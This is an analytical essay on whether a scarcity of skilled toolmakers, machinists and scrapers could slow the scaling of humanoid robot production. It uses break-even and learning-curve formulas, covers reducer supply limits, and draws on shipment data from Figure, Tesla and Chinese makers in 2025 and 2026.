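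A pin maker who could sell only 100 pins a day would have no use for ten specialists, because they would stand idle or keep switching between operations. Smith concluded that the size of the market limits the division of labour. *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Stigler, 1951) applies this to whole industries. A young industry needs unfamiliar materials and machines that nobody sells, so its firms must design and often build their own equipment, and recruit skilled labour. Early cotton mills each had a machine shop to build and repair their machines. Once an industry is large enough, specialist firms take over these tasks, and some train the skilled workers.

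The humanoid robot industry is at the early stage that Stigler describes. Figure found no established suppliers for most of what it needed, so it designed almost the entire robot from scratch, including the motors, sensors and battery pack. It also hired people who had spent their careers designing production lines. Even once there is enough work for specialist suppliers, they may not appear right away. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* (de Fontenay and Hogendorn, 2005) extends Stigler's argument mathematically and shows that coordination failures can keep an industry from splitting efficiently into specialist firms. For example, a toolmaking firm might wait for orders before it starts up, while robot makers wait for such a firm to exist before they place any.

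In 1979 Robert Hayes and Steven Wheelwright charted production volume against process. One side of the chart runs from custom products made in small numbers to standard goods made in huge numbers. The other runs from the job shop, where people do varied work largely by hand, to automated continuous flow. They argued that a firm succeeds when its positions on the two sides match. *An Empirical Analysis of the Product-Process Matrix* found a strong correlation between process and customisation at 144 American plants. But *The diminishing utility of the product/process matrix*, a study of American power tool makers, found that the chart described much of what firms did up to 1980 and that later changes in technology and practice had weakened it, so the volume at which a firm should change its process evidently isn't fixed.

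### The break-even number of units

Let F be the fixed cost of redesigning the work, c_s the cost of a unit made by skilled workers and c_n the cost of a unit made by novices after the redesign. Making N units costs N × c_s with skilled workers and F + N × c_n with novices. The two are equal at the volume threshold, N*:

N* = F / (c_s − c_n)

Ham (1968), an engineer writing for the United Nations' industrial development agency, uses the same formula to choose between two sets of tooling.

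Suppose that redesigning the elbow joint costs $2 million, of which $1.2 million is for engineering and $0.8 million is for steel, machining and trials. The engineering consists of designing the process, the fixtures and the gauges, and writing the instructions. If the redesign saves $400 a unit, N* is 5,000. The table shows what happens if AI makes the engineering cheaper.

| Illustrative case | Engineering | Steel, machining and trials | F | N* |
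|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering at today's cost | $1.2 million | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | 5,000 |
| AI does most of the engineering | $0.1 million | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | 2,250 |
| Engineering is free | $0 | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | 2,000 |

Cheap engineering more than halves the threshold, but even free engineering can't bring it below 2,000. The gain depends on how much of F is engineering. The blogger Vernon, in *Manufacturing and the US Economy*, thinks the share is high for moulds and dies. He writes that a block of tool steel isn't very expensive and that a machine can often cut it into a mould within hours. Most of the cost is skilled labour and office work, especially in design and testing. He expects software to generate the designs and program the machines.

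Testing is harder to remove than design, because someone has to put the mould in a press and see what comes out. Small workshops already skimp on trials. According to Seco Tools' *Realities of today's manufacturing production economics*, shops that make many products in short runs have no time to test how long a cutting tool lasts, so they guess cautiously and throw it away with much of its life left. AI might improve the guess, but new moulds would still need to be tested in a press.

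The threshold also varies widely from part to part. Vernon puts the break-even run for moulds and dies at hundreds of thousands of parts, compared with 5,000 in the example. The formula gives a similar figure when the saving per part is small. A $200,000 mould that saves $1 a part breaks even at 200,000 parts.

The threshold applies to the number of units made to one design. Ham's fuller version of the calculation allows for interest, maintenance and the years before a tool becomes obsolete. If a company keeps improving its robot, its tools may be obsolete within months. Figure designed its first production line for up to 12,000 robots a year, or 3,000 a quarter. If its engineers changed the design of a joint every quarter, 3,000 units would be too few to repay redesigning the work for novices at a threshold of 5,000, but enough at a threshold of 2,250. Cheap engineering would lower the threshold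 and so let a company change its robot more often without going back to skilled assembly.

A company that can't find enough skilled people should do the same calculation in skilled hours. CNCCookbook, a website for machinists, describes a machinist spending six hours on a fixture that saves an operator six hours of loading. It says this may be "not the best trade off", and for a company short of machinists it would be a bad one. By contrast, a redesign that took 4,000 skilled hours and saved eight per unit would recover those hours after 500 units, however long it took to recover the money.

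### How labour per unit falls

The formula treats unit costs as constant, but they fall with practice. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost or labour per unit falls each time cumulative production doubles. If r is the learning rate as a fraction and L₁ is the labour in the first unit, the labour in the nth unit is

Lₙ = L₁ × n^b, where b = log(1 − r) / log 2

For a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about −0.32. Engineers call this an 80 percent curve, because each doubling of cumulative output cuts the labour per unit to 80 percent of what it was. In a worked example by Johnstone (2022), the first unit takes 20,000 hours and the 150th takes 3,986.

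The rule has two versions. Wright's applies to the average cost of all units made so far, while J. R. Crawford's, from 1947, applies to the cost of each individual unit (Ahern and Ritschel, 2025). With a learning rate of 20 percent, the second unit costs 20 percent less than the first under Crawford's version, which is the one given above. Under Wright's, it costs 40 percent less, because the average cost of the two units has to be 20 percent below the cost of the first.

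The first aircraft of a new type can take several times as much labour as later ones. Fehrm (2023), in the airliner engineering column *Bjorn's Corner*, writes that the first airliners of a new type can cost up to six times as much to produce as those after the first 400 to 500, which implies a learning rate of about 18 percent. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records for all 250 of its L-1011 airliners. The 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first took. Mishina's figures for the B-17 bombers that Boeing built in Seattle show an even larger drop, from an average of 142,837 hours per airframe for the first five of the production version, in September 1941, to 15,316 by August 1944.

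Skilled workers also get faster with practice, so the break-even calculation should use their average cost per unit over the whole planned run, including the later, cheaper units. If practice cut the average saving in the example from $400 to $300 per unit, the threshold would rise from 5,000 to about 6,700 units.

Benkard and Mishina disagree about where the learning is stored. Benkard thinks that in airliner production it is mostly in the workers. The hours per L-1011 rose again after the 112th plane. Benkard attributes this to Lockheed losing experience when it laid people off and had to retrain others, and to a new model that used only part of what the workers knew. But Boeing's hours per B-17 fell while its workforce became less experienced. Craftsmen built the early planes. Many of them then enlisted or became supervisors, and novices, most of them women, built the planes at peak output.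 Mishina concludes that the learning was stored in the production system, meaning the tooling, the procedures and the flow of parts through the plant.

The difference in volume probably explains much of this. Lockheed built between 4 and 42 planes a year, while Boeing built as many as 362 in a month. That volume justified making about 70,000 dies and jigs (a jig holds the part and guides the tool), most of them before mass production began. Boeing's tooling superintendent gave much of the credit to parts that fitted together without rework. Two aircraft programmes can't prove a general rule, but they fit the idea that low-volume production relies on skilled workers, while high-volume production builds that skill into the tooling.

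### The break-even in time

In a race to build robots, a company may care less about cost than about how soon it has the number it needs. Let T be the time the redesign takes before the first unit appears, d_s the time between units with skilled workers and d_n the time between units after the redesign. Skilled workers finish N units after N × d_s, and the redesigned line finishes them after T + N × d_n. The redesign is faster above

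N*(time) = T / (d_s − d_n)

Figure's change from machining to moulding is an example. The company cut many parts of its Figure 02 prototype from solid metal on computer-controlled machines. For the next model, Figure 03, it redesigned nearly every component, largely for moulding, casting and stamping. It reports that parts that once took over a week to machine now take under 20 seconds with steel moulds. At that speed, one mould could make a part for each of 12,000 robots in less than three days.

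Figure calls the cost of the change high but gives no number, and the 20 seconds exclude the time needed to make the mould. According to MIT's guide, production moulds take about three months, or 13 weeks. If one machine takes exactly a week to make each part, the mould is faster for any order of more than 13 parts. If machining costs an assumed $50 an hour, a week of it costs $8,400, so a $100,000 mould would pay for itself after 12 parts. These are presumably Figure's most extreme parts, but they suggest that machining some components is worthwhile only for runs of up to a dozen or so.

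Which method is faster depends on how many machines the company has. With 100 machines, it could machine 100 parts a week, and the volume above which moulding is faster would rise to 1,300 parts. A company that needed 1,000 parts would have them in 10 weeks by machining and in just over 13 by moulding. With only 50 machines, machining would take 20 weeks, so moulding would be faster.

A shortage of machinists makes redesign more attractive because it slows the skilled method. This weakens the argument that production would start slowly, which holds that scarce skill and small volumes reinforce each other. Redesign helps less if both methods need the same people. A company would ideally machine its first parts while it waited for the moulds, but the machinists who could cut robot parts are often the ones who could cut the moulds.

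AI could also shorten the wait. If five of the 13 weeks were design work and AI did it in a day or two, the threshold with 100 machines would fall from 1,300 parts to about 800. The remaining eight weeks would be spent cutting, finishing and testing the mould.

Extensive tooling can delay production when output is needed quickly. Ford built a plant at Willow Run, Michigan, to make B-24 bombers using car-industry methods, with permanent steel dies, elaborate fixtures and moving conveyors. Mishina writes that the plant was highly efficient once it ran, but that sorting out the technical details took so long that the war ended before it reached peak capacity. Boeing used a more flexible layout and delivered its first production B-17s 14 months after the government's letter of intent. Ford's approach might have been better in a longer war. A robot maker would face the same choice, and could reasonably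 begin with cheaper, less durable tooling even if it expected to need millions of robots eventually. Figure says, however, that its tooled line went from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days.

### Small batches without skill and large ones with it

The second premise of the argument for a slow start was that making things in small numbers takes skill. SendCutSend, an American company that cuts custom metal parts, is a good counterexample. As Vernon describes it, a customer uploads a design, and software checks whether the company can make the part, sets a price, programs the machines and schedules the job. Workers load sheets of metal into a laser cutter, remove the parts, and perhaps spend a few seconds on each at another machine. A part may need only a few minutes of labour. The company has about 350 employees and more than $100 million in annual sales.

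Each part SendCutSend makes may be one of a kind, but the process is the same for thousands of customers. The company paid once to simplify cutting and bending, and it spreads that cost over every design it receives. Adjustable fixtures also spread one cost over many different parts, on a smaller scale. Carr Lane, which makes workholding equipment, distinguishes permanent fixtures, used for high volumes, from modular and general-purpose ones, which suit limited production. The volume in the break-even formula can therefore be the total output of a process across all designs, and novices could do much of a new robot factory's one-off work if that work resembled what other people were ordering.

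This works best for brackets, covers and other parts that a laser or a standard machine can make. It helps less with making a precision gearbox or commissioning a new line, where the difficulty is getting particular parts to work together. Some makers may also choose designs that suit the simple processes. A sheet-metal robot forearm might be heavier than a die-cast one, but novices could make the first hundred without waiting for a die.

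High volume doesn't always remove the need for skill. *Not all technological change is equal*, by Combemale, Whitefoot and colleagues, uses shop-floor data from four semiconductor firms. According to an earlier summary by Combemale, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), when a firm merges several parts into one, separate low-skill and high-skill tasks become a single medium-skill task in which mistakes cost more. Figure cut the number of parts in its robot to save assembly time, so some of the remaining jobs may be harder to give to novices.

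Automation can shift the demand for skill in a similar way. Vernon points out that robot arms replace hourly workers but need programmers, maintenance technicians and skilled installers, whose labour usually costs far more than the arm. At Boeing, production planning and control grew from 200 people in 1939 to 2,960 in 1945, though the later figure includes staff working on another bomber. Boeing needed less skill on the shop floor partly because it had added so many skilled office staff. AI could take over planning and programming sooner than other skilled work, since neither requires manual labour.

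Low production volume is therefore a rough guide to whether a job needs skill. The premise is strongest when both the process and the product are new, and weakest when an existing process can make the new part.

### Instructing the worker instead

With AI-directed labour, a novice can do the job without it being redesigned. The novice would build the whole elbow joint at the fitter's bench while an AI system watched through a headset camera and explained each measurement and adjustment. The company would pay for the headset and the computing, but could reuse both for the next design.

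Instruction therefore has no fixed cost per design comparable to that of a set of fixtures. The AI system would need the drawings and some way to learn how a particular machine behaves, but F would be close to zero, and instruction could pay for itself from the first unit. If it worked, small production runs would no longer require skilled workers, even if tooling remained expensive.

Instructing novices would still have to produce good joints at a tolerable cost. Instructed novices would probably work more slowly than a fitter and spoil more parts. If their joints therefore cost more than a fitter's, instruction would not break even at any volume. A company in a race might use it anyway, because every fitter would already be busy and the joints would otherwise not get made.

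Instruction is least likely to help with steps that depend on touch, as when a fitter feels a bearing start to go in crooked. An AI system could warn a novice only if a camera or sensor detected the misalignment. A simple fixture that held the bearing straight might be worth making even for ten joints, and the AI system could talk the novice through the other steps.

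## Which stages of a first robot factory are one-off work

To mass-produce a new robot, a company has to build prototypes, order moulds and dies, make assembly fixtures and obtain machine tools precise enough for the gears. It then has to install and commission everything, and find out why some of the first robots fail their tests. A second factory for the same robot can reuse much of this work, such as the drawings and the list of known faults, but somebody still has to polish every new mould and align every new grinding machine.

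Making robots in small numbers is a separate problem from making production machines in small numbers. A company can move beyond small numbers of robots within months of opening its line, but the industry can keep needing only small numbers of some production machines for as long as it exists. A factory making half a million robots a year might need only about a hundred of a particular grinding machine, just as chip plants buy only dozens of the most advanced chip-making machines each year.

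Most of the trades involved take years to learn. An older edition of the US government's careers handbook, *How to Become a Machinist or Tool and Die Maker*, puts a toolmaker's training at four or five years. The current edition, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, adds that trainees often begin as machine operators and gradually take on harder work.

| Stage | Work that depends on hand or judgement | Main trades | Usual training |
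|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype robots | Machining single parts, fitting joints, finding out why one binds | Machinists, technicians, engineers | Several years for a machinist |
| Moulds and dies | Polishing, fitting, correcting after trials | Toolmakers | Four or five years |
| Assembly fixtures | Dividing the assembly into stations, adjusting fixtures until parts sit properly | Manufacturing engineers, toolmakers | A degree and experience of earlier lines, or a toolmaker's training |
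| Precision machine tools | Scraping and aligning sliding surfaces | Fitters and scrapers | Ten years or more to master scraping |
| Installation and commissioning | Levelling machines, setting them up, judging the first parts | Millwrights, machinery mechanics, setters | About four years for a millwright |
| Faults in the first months | Tracing a failure to its cause | Test and quality engineers, technicians | Mostly experience with similar products |

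### Prototypes and assembly fixtures

Machinists cut many prototype parts one at a time. The parts often don't fit together at first, and the assembler has to work out whether the part, the drawing or the order of assembly is wrong. While building its Figure 02 prototype, Figure timed every process from cutting the parts to final assembly. Most of the assembly time came from the number of parts and how the company made them.

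Manufacturing engineers then divide the assembly into stations, as in the elbow-joint example. At Figure, they also ask the robot's designers for changes that would make it quicker to build. The company had spent about eight months on its manufacturing process when it announced the factory.

Most of this work doesn't have to be repeated. A second factory needs no prototypes, and a machine shop can copy the fixtures from proven drawings. The company needs more prototypes only when it redesigns the robot.

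### Cutting and correcting moulds and dies

Computer-controlled machines do most of the cutting when a toolmaker makes an injection mould. The toolmaker often leaves a little extra steel wherever the final size is uncertain, because grinding metal away is much easier than welding it back on. The toolmaker then assembles the mould, checks that its moving parts slide and its halves close tightly, and sends it to a press for a trial.

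The first parts from a new mould are rarely right, because plastic shrinks as it cools. A thick rib shrinks more than the thin wall beside it, so a flat cover may come out bent. The toolmaker and the moulding company then have to decide whether to change the steel, the cooling or the press settings. According to Mack, an American plastics manufacturer, delivery dates for moulds usually refer to these first samples, which take 2 to 16 weeks. Corrections come afterwards, followed by one or two weeks of polishing or texturing and another trial, so a robot maker that plans to start production on the delivery date will be too early.

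Stamping dies, which press sheet metal into shape between two halves, can take even longer to correct. The sheet thins where it stretches and thickens elsewhere, so the gap between the halves has to vary from place to place. Toolmakers adjust the gap in a process called die spotting. FormingWorld's *Real Die Spotting* describes how Franci, a toolmaking firm in Lecco, Italy, does this for car fenders.

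Spotting starts with the binder, the part of the die that clamps the edge of the sheet. Franci's toolmakers paint the sheet blue where the binder will touch it, then close the press. The paint rubs off where the metal surfaces touch, and the toolmakers grind 0.05 mm from those places and try again. Franci's tool shop manager calls this trial and error, and says the binder alone can take a week. Spotting a whole set of dies, which shapes the part in four operations, may take four to five months.

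FormingWorld estimates that trials and corrections take about 40 percent of the time needed to engineer and make a tool, and that spotting accounts for 70 to 80 percent of that. Spotting, which is manual, therefore takes up roughly 30 percent of the schedule. Most robot dies should take less than four months to spot, because a humanoid robot has no panel as large as a car fender and smaller dies generally need less work.

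Software has already replaced some of the toolmaker's judgement. In The Fabricator's *Three tips for reducing die tryout time in stamping*, a toolmaker remembers when engineers had no simulations and made educated guesses. Toolmakers spent so long altering the results that they joked about "designing the dies while in the press".

FormingWorld's *Is it Time to Change the Die Spotting Workflow?* describes a recent project in which the Chinese carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling simulated how a sheet would thin and milled the die to match. After 140 hours of spotting, the die reached a spotting rate, a measure of how much of the surface makes proper contact, of 58 percent. An earlier project reached only 40 percent after 224 hours. The two projects may not have been equally difficult, and the site regularly features the simulation software involved. Franci's customers usually want 80 percent before they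 start to approve a die, so even the better result probably left plenty to do by hand.

A second set of the same dies should go faster, because toolmakers can measure the corrected surfaces and mill the copy to match. But the fit also depends on how much the press bends under load, so a copy for another press would still need some spotting. In FormingWorld's *Tryout Productivity Improvements*, an engineer at the simulation company AutoForm writes that the skilled staff who do this work are often overburdened, especially when the parts are critical.

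### Building precision machine tools

Each mould or die is made for one product. A grinding machine can make parts for many products, so its builder sells the same model to many customers, though rarely in large numbers.

In *The Mother Machine*, Kakinuma, an engineer at Keio University in Japan, explains that machine tools are hard to make because a part can't be more precise than the machine that cut it. Industrial robots can position a tool to within about ten micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre), while machine tools can position it to within less than one.

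Hand scraping is an old way around this rule, which, taken literally, would stop anyone from building a better machine tool than the ones they already had. Modern Machine Shop's *The Art and Science of Hand-Scraping Ways on CNC Machine Tools* describes how a worker coats one sliding surface with blue pigment and rests it on the surface it will slide against. The pigment marks the high spots, which the worker shaves off with a hand-held blade. The worker repeats this until the surfaces touch at about eight points per square inch. The hollows hold oil, without which very flat surfaces tend to seize. An average machine tool has about six components with surfaces that suit scraping.

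Each round of cutting and checking corrects errors left by the last, so the surface can end up flatter than any machine had cut it. The accuracy comes from taking light cuts and checking often, as the worker's hand isn't accurate to a micrometre.

Oßwald, Gissel and Lochmahr (2020) studied this skill in *Macroanalysis of Hand Scraping*. They had two experienced workers each scrape a cast-iron block, ten centimetres square, as they would a machine part, and recorded the force and position of every stroke. One worker pressed harder and made about 200 strokes in nearly every pass. The other made fewer strokes in the later passes and cut only about half as deep. Both finished with an even pattern after five passes. The number of contact points stopped rising after the second pass, and Oßwald and colleagues presume that the workers used the remaining passes to make the surface flat and uniform.

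The two workers' surfaces differed from each other more than either worker's surface changed from one pass to the next. This makes it harder to write down the correct method, but it is encouraging for automation because a machine wouldn't have to copy one particular person's strokes. Inspecting the surface may be easier to automate than scraping it. *Cascaded Segmentation U-Net for Quality Evaluation of Scraping Workpiece* compares a camera system with three scraping workers who estimated the contact points from experience. The workers' estimates differed considerably from the system's, while the system gave fairly stable results from different camera angles.

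Attempts to automate the scraping itself have made some progress. Oßwald and colleagues knew of several research machines in 2020 but none on the market. *Design and experimental research of a novel automatic scraping machine* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes another. Nikon's undated product page, *Scraping*, reports that one of the company's laser machines measured a surface scraped by an artisan and reproduced it on a cast-iron plate with an error of less than a micrometre. Nikon says the artisan's skill takes at least ten years to master.

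One obstacle is size. Nikon's *Laser subtractive processing machine Lasermeister 1000S* lists a maximum workpiece size of 50 centimetres square and 18 centimetres high, and a maximum weight of 80 kilograms. The machine itself weighs six tonnes, so its own frame is almost certainly too large for it to scrape. The other obstacle is that making two large castings fit each other is harder than copying a finished pattern onto a plate. Neither obstacle looks permanent, since a builder could mount a laser or a powered scraper on a larger frame and have it alternate between measuring and cutting.

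Several machine builders still scrape parts by hand. Kyoritsu Seiki's *Scraping* says the Japanese company scrapes the bed, wheel head and circular base of its grinding machines, and that the number of skilled people is falling. MTDCNC's *Turcite's Role in Precision Machining* (2026) describes Nakamura-Tome scraping sliding surfaces in April 2026. A Japanese maker of tool grinders told The Worldfolio that some techniques, including scraping, can only be done by hand. It said it can keep training its staff because they expect to stay until they retire.

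Okuma America's *The Case for Hand Scraping* says the industry has largely abandoned hand scraping because of the time and skilled labour it takes, though Okuma sells scraped machines and argues that nothing else works as well. Some builders cut oil grooves by machine. Others screw on precision rails, which customers can replace when they wear out, though someone still has to grind those rails accurately. A sudden rise in orders would give builders that still scrape by hand a reason to switch where they could do so without losing too much accuracy.

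Scraping also doesn't fit neatly into the argument for a slow start. In that argument, work takes skill when its method is not yet routine. But a scraper may have done the same job on the same model of machine for twenty years, and the work still takes skill because each casting comes out slightly different.

### The reducer as a test case

A reducer is the gearbox between a motor and a joint. It turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière compared the parts in a typical humanoid with the world's current output of each, and found that reducers were the tightest limit.

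| Type of reducer | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, also called RV | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, also called harmonic | about 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

The limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid rather than a factory robot arm, so the real limit today is lower. It also assumes fairly simple hands. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. They add that robots in the first big markets, such as warehouses, can use simpler hands. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would run short next, at 1.25 million humanoids a year.

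Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even on current plans, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand soared, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million. They point out that reducers need accuracy in micrometres, not the nanometres computer chips need, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers accept low margins and invest aggressively. Their suppliers and customers are often in the same industrial districts, so they can improve designs quickly.

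These are good reasons to think that companies will want to build reducer factories and will learn to run them, but they are weaker evidence about where the machines for those factories will come from. *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025) reports that China now makes more than 80 percent of RV reducers but imports around 90 percent of the equipment for making them, mostly from Japan. A Chinese expansion would therefore begin with orders to Japanese machine builders.

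The equipment differs by type of reducer. EMAG, a German machine builder, lists turning, gear-cutting and grinding machines for the flexible toothed ring in a harmonic reducer. For the disc in a cycloidal reducer, it lists a turning machine and two grinding machines. The Junker Group, which makes grinding machines, describes grinding as necessary for all three types. Both companies have a commercial interest in recommending grinding, but an engineer's blog gives a similar account. *The Technical Gap in Chinese Robot Reducers*, by zanerobotics, puts the tolerance for the teeth of a harmonic reducer's flexible ring at about ten micrometres, which modern computer-controlled machines can achieve. The teeth of a cycloidal disc must be accurate to one micrometre, which takes specialised grinding machines or cutting with an electrified wire.

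Each grinder needs a setter, the machinist who prepares a machine for a particular job. The setter mounts and shapes the grinding wheel, grinds a few discs, measures them and corrects the settings. At a tolerance of one micrometre, a slightly warmer workshop or a worn wheel is enough to spoil a disc. Once the process is stable, a less skilled operator or a robot can load the machine while the setter looks after several others. The first set-up takes the most judgement. For later machines of the same model, the setter can start with the same program and settings but still has to adjust them for differences between machines.

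A rough calculation gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose the world wanted to make 5 million humanoids a year with four cycloidal reducers each, and that each reducer contained two discs. If grinding a disc took ten minutes and each grinder ran for 6,000 hours a year, then:

- 5 million × 4 × 2 = 40 million discs a year
- 6,000 hours × 6 discs an hour = 36,000 discs per grinder a year
- 40 million ÷ 36,000 = about 1,100 grinders

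The ten minutes is a guess, and doubling it would double the number of grinding machines needed. On the same assumptions, today's output of cycloidal reducers would keep about 110 machines busy, so builders would have to supply about 1,000 more. If each new machine had six different scraped components, 6,000 components would need scraping, but only 1,000 of each kind, probably divided among several builders. At that volume, redesigning the work for novices might not be worthwhile, even though the robots would be made by the million.

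The number of new grinders needed depends on how fast reducer production grows. In a year when production doubles, builders have to deliver as many grinders as the industry already owns. When production levels off, they sell only replacements. A faster industrial explosion would therefore concentrate the demand for scrapers and setters into fewer years.

Skilled assembly and testing could also slow the expansion. An RV reducer contains 20 to 30 precision parts. According to zanerobotics, experienced technicians adjust the clearances during assembly and judge partly by touch and sound whether the gears mesh properly. A new RV design needs at least two to three years of field use to prove that it lasts. More skilled workers wouldn't shorten that period much, but a robot maker in a hurry could skip it by fitting unproven reducers and replacing those that failed.

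Designers could also avoid the most difficult reducers. Harmonic reducers are easier to make, and the Chinese company Leaderdrive had 15 percent of the world market by 2023, according to Cheung. But harmonic reducers carry less load, so they suit wrists better than hips. Some humanoids' legs instead use planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push. However, EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* specifies high-precision grinding and tolerances below ten micrometres for these too.

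### Installing the line and correcting its faults

When the machines arrive, millwrights and machinery mechanics level them, bolt them down and connect them. A grinder on an uneven base can twist slightly and cut inaccurate parts even if its builder aligned it perfectly. Much of the paperwork and many of the settings can be reused in the next factory, but someone has to level and test each machine again.

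More faults appear once robots start coming off the line. When Figure had delivered more than 350 of its Figure 03 robots, just over 80 percent were passing their final tests at the first attempt, and the rest needed more work. The rate on the battery line was 99.3 percent. Small failure rates add up in a machine with many parts. If a robot had 30 joints and each had a 99.3 percent chance of working, all 30 would work in about 81 percent of robots.

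Figure had to qualify hundreds of suppliers to keep bad parts off the line. It also added more than 50 inspection points during assembly and more than 80 tests of each finished robot, including thousands of cycles of squats, shoulder presses and jogging. If a knee fails during these tests, an engineer or technician has to work out whether the cause was a badly ground gear, a loose bolt or a mistake in the design.

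Figure found some faults only when it ran more robots for longer. A company can't prevent all of these by hiring better engineers before it opens the factory, because it needs a large number of robots to find them. Once it corrects a design fault, every later factory benefits, but it may have to find faults that come from a particular supplier or machine again at each site.

### What buying and converting equipment saves

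A robot company can order moulds from established toolmakers, buy grinders from a catalogue and take over a working car plant rather than make all this equipment itself. Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year is based on converting such plants on a large scale. Denain and Rivière give the example of Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant at Louisville, which switched from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months.

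They think conversion would help much less in China, where a company in a hurry can build a new plant about as fast as an American company can convert an old one, even though the American company already has its building. Differences between the countries may explain some of this, but the similar times suggest that equipping and commissioning a line can take up most of the time needed to build a new plant.

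| Stage | What a second factory for the same robot can reuse | What converting a car plant saves |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype robots | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| Moulds and dies | Designs, cutting programs and measured corrections | Presses and perhaps a toolroom, but not the moulds and dies |
| Assembly fixtures | Designs and instructions | Little beyond general-purpose clamps and stands |
| Precision machine tools | The choice of machines and most settings, but not the machines | General machine tools, and any gear grinders that suit reducers |
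| Installation and commissioning | Procedures and test programs | Foundations, power, cranes and equipment that already runs |
| Faults in the first months | Corrections to the design and the tests | Time spent training staff, but not the search for the new robot's faults |

Machine builders can supply only so much new equipment at a time. A company can get its grinders sooner by paying more, but if builders have no spare capacity, another customer will have to wait. This limit would hardly matter for the first robot factory, but it could slow an industry trying to open twenty at once.

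Converting gear grinders could raise the reducer limit more directly than converting any other equipment. Automatic car gearboxes contain planetary gears, so some of the machines that make them could probably make planetary reducers for robots. They would be less useful for cycloidal discs, which need specialised grinders. Denain and Rivière find that planetary and cycloidal reducers each limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, so making more planetary reducers would not be enough to build more robots of the design they examined. The designers would also have to replace its four cycloidal reducers with another type.

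## What humanoid robot production in 2025 and 2026 shows

Humanoid makers delivered about 16,000 robots in 2025 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Many of these companies were setting up their first real production line, the stage that is supposed to need skilled people. Their experience tests the first two premises, that early production is done in small numbers and that such work takes skill. It is a much weaker test of whether skilled people are scarce, because only a few companies were competing for them.

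### How many robots there are and what they do

The figure for 2025 comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Omdia, another research firm, counted more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). Counts for the first half of 2026 differ more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers.

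Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Counterpoint figure in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That is about 45 percent above the average quarter in the first half of the year. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times that of 2025. Shipments would then be doubling roughly every seven months, a little slower than the six months that Denain and Rivière found but distrusted.

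According to Omdia, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 robots in 2025, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most. So the first premise, that makers produce small numbers of robots, describes the American makers well but not the Chinese leaders.

Most of the robots did little productive work. According to Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026), more than 60 percent went into entertainment, research, education and data collection, and about 19 percent guided visitors or shoppers. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and logistics for 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots worldwide. Retail, theme parks and public places produced most of the growth in the third quarter. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*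 (2026) puts industrial and commercial use above 70 percent. The two counts may define commercial use differently, since robots that entertain visitors at a theme park could also be counted as commercial.

Robots that dance or greet shoppers don't need hands that can fit a bearing or gears that can withstand running three shifts a day. The shipment totals therefore overstate how many robots useful for building more robots the industry could make.

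### Tesla's wait for hands

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that the company would build about 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that Tesla fell far short of that number. Musk admitted a year after his prediction that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

Problems with the hand's design were the main reason Tesla scaled back production of its Optimus robot. TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025) relays a report from The Information, a technology news site, that Tesla cut its goal for the end of the year from at least 5,000 robots to 2,000. Tesla reportedly also stopped assembly for a time and was left with a stock of bodies that had no hands or forearms, and no clear date for finishing them.

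Tesla's delay is the best documented in the industry, and a shortage of toolmakers doesn't seem to have caused it. Tesla could build robot bodies faster than it could settle on a hand design, so more workers building bodies would have put more bodies in storage. A shortage of machinists could still have slowed work on the hand, because every new version needs new prototype parts, but nobody outside Tesla can tell whether it did.

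Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, in early May 2026, then dismantled the line and began installing one for its Optimus robots. Musk expected the change to take four months and doubted that any other company had ever done it so fast. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the robot line as under construction.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, summarizes a later account from The Information. Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in small test batches in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. It moved workers and engineers from the old car line to the robots, along with dozens more from the Model Y. Managers hoped to make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year on a continuous automated line. But the hands broke easily, parts didn't line up during assembly, and suppliers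 couldn't maintain quality as volumes rose.

Tesla itself announced on 21 October, with its third-quarter results, that Optimus production had begun at Fremont and that the first production-quality robots had come off the line (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Tesla presumably regards the several hundred robots a week in August as test builds. It said its process could make a commercial product, but that both the hardware and the process still needed changes. It gave no output figure and left the Optimus entry in its factory capacity table blank.

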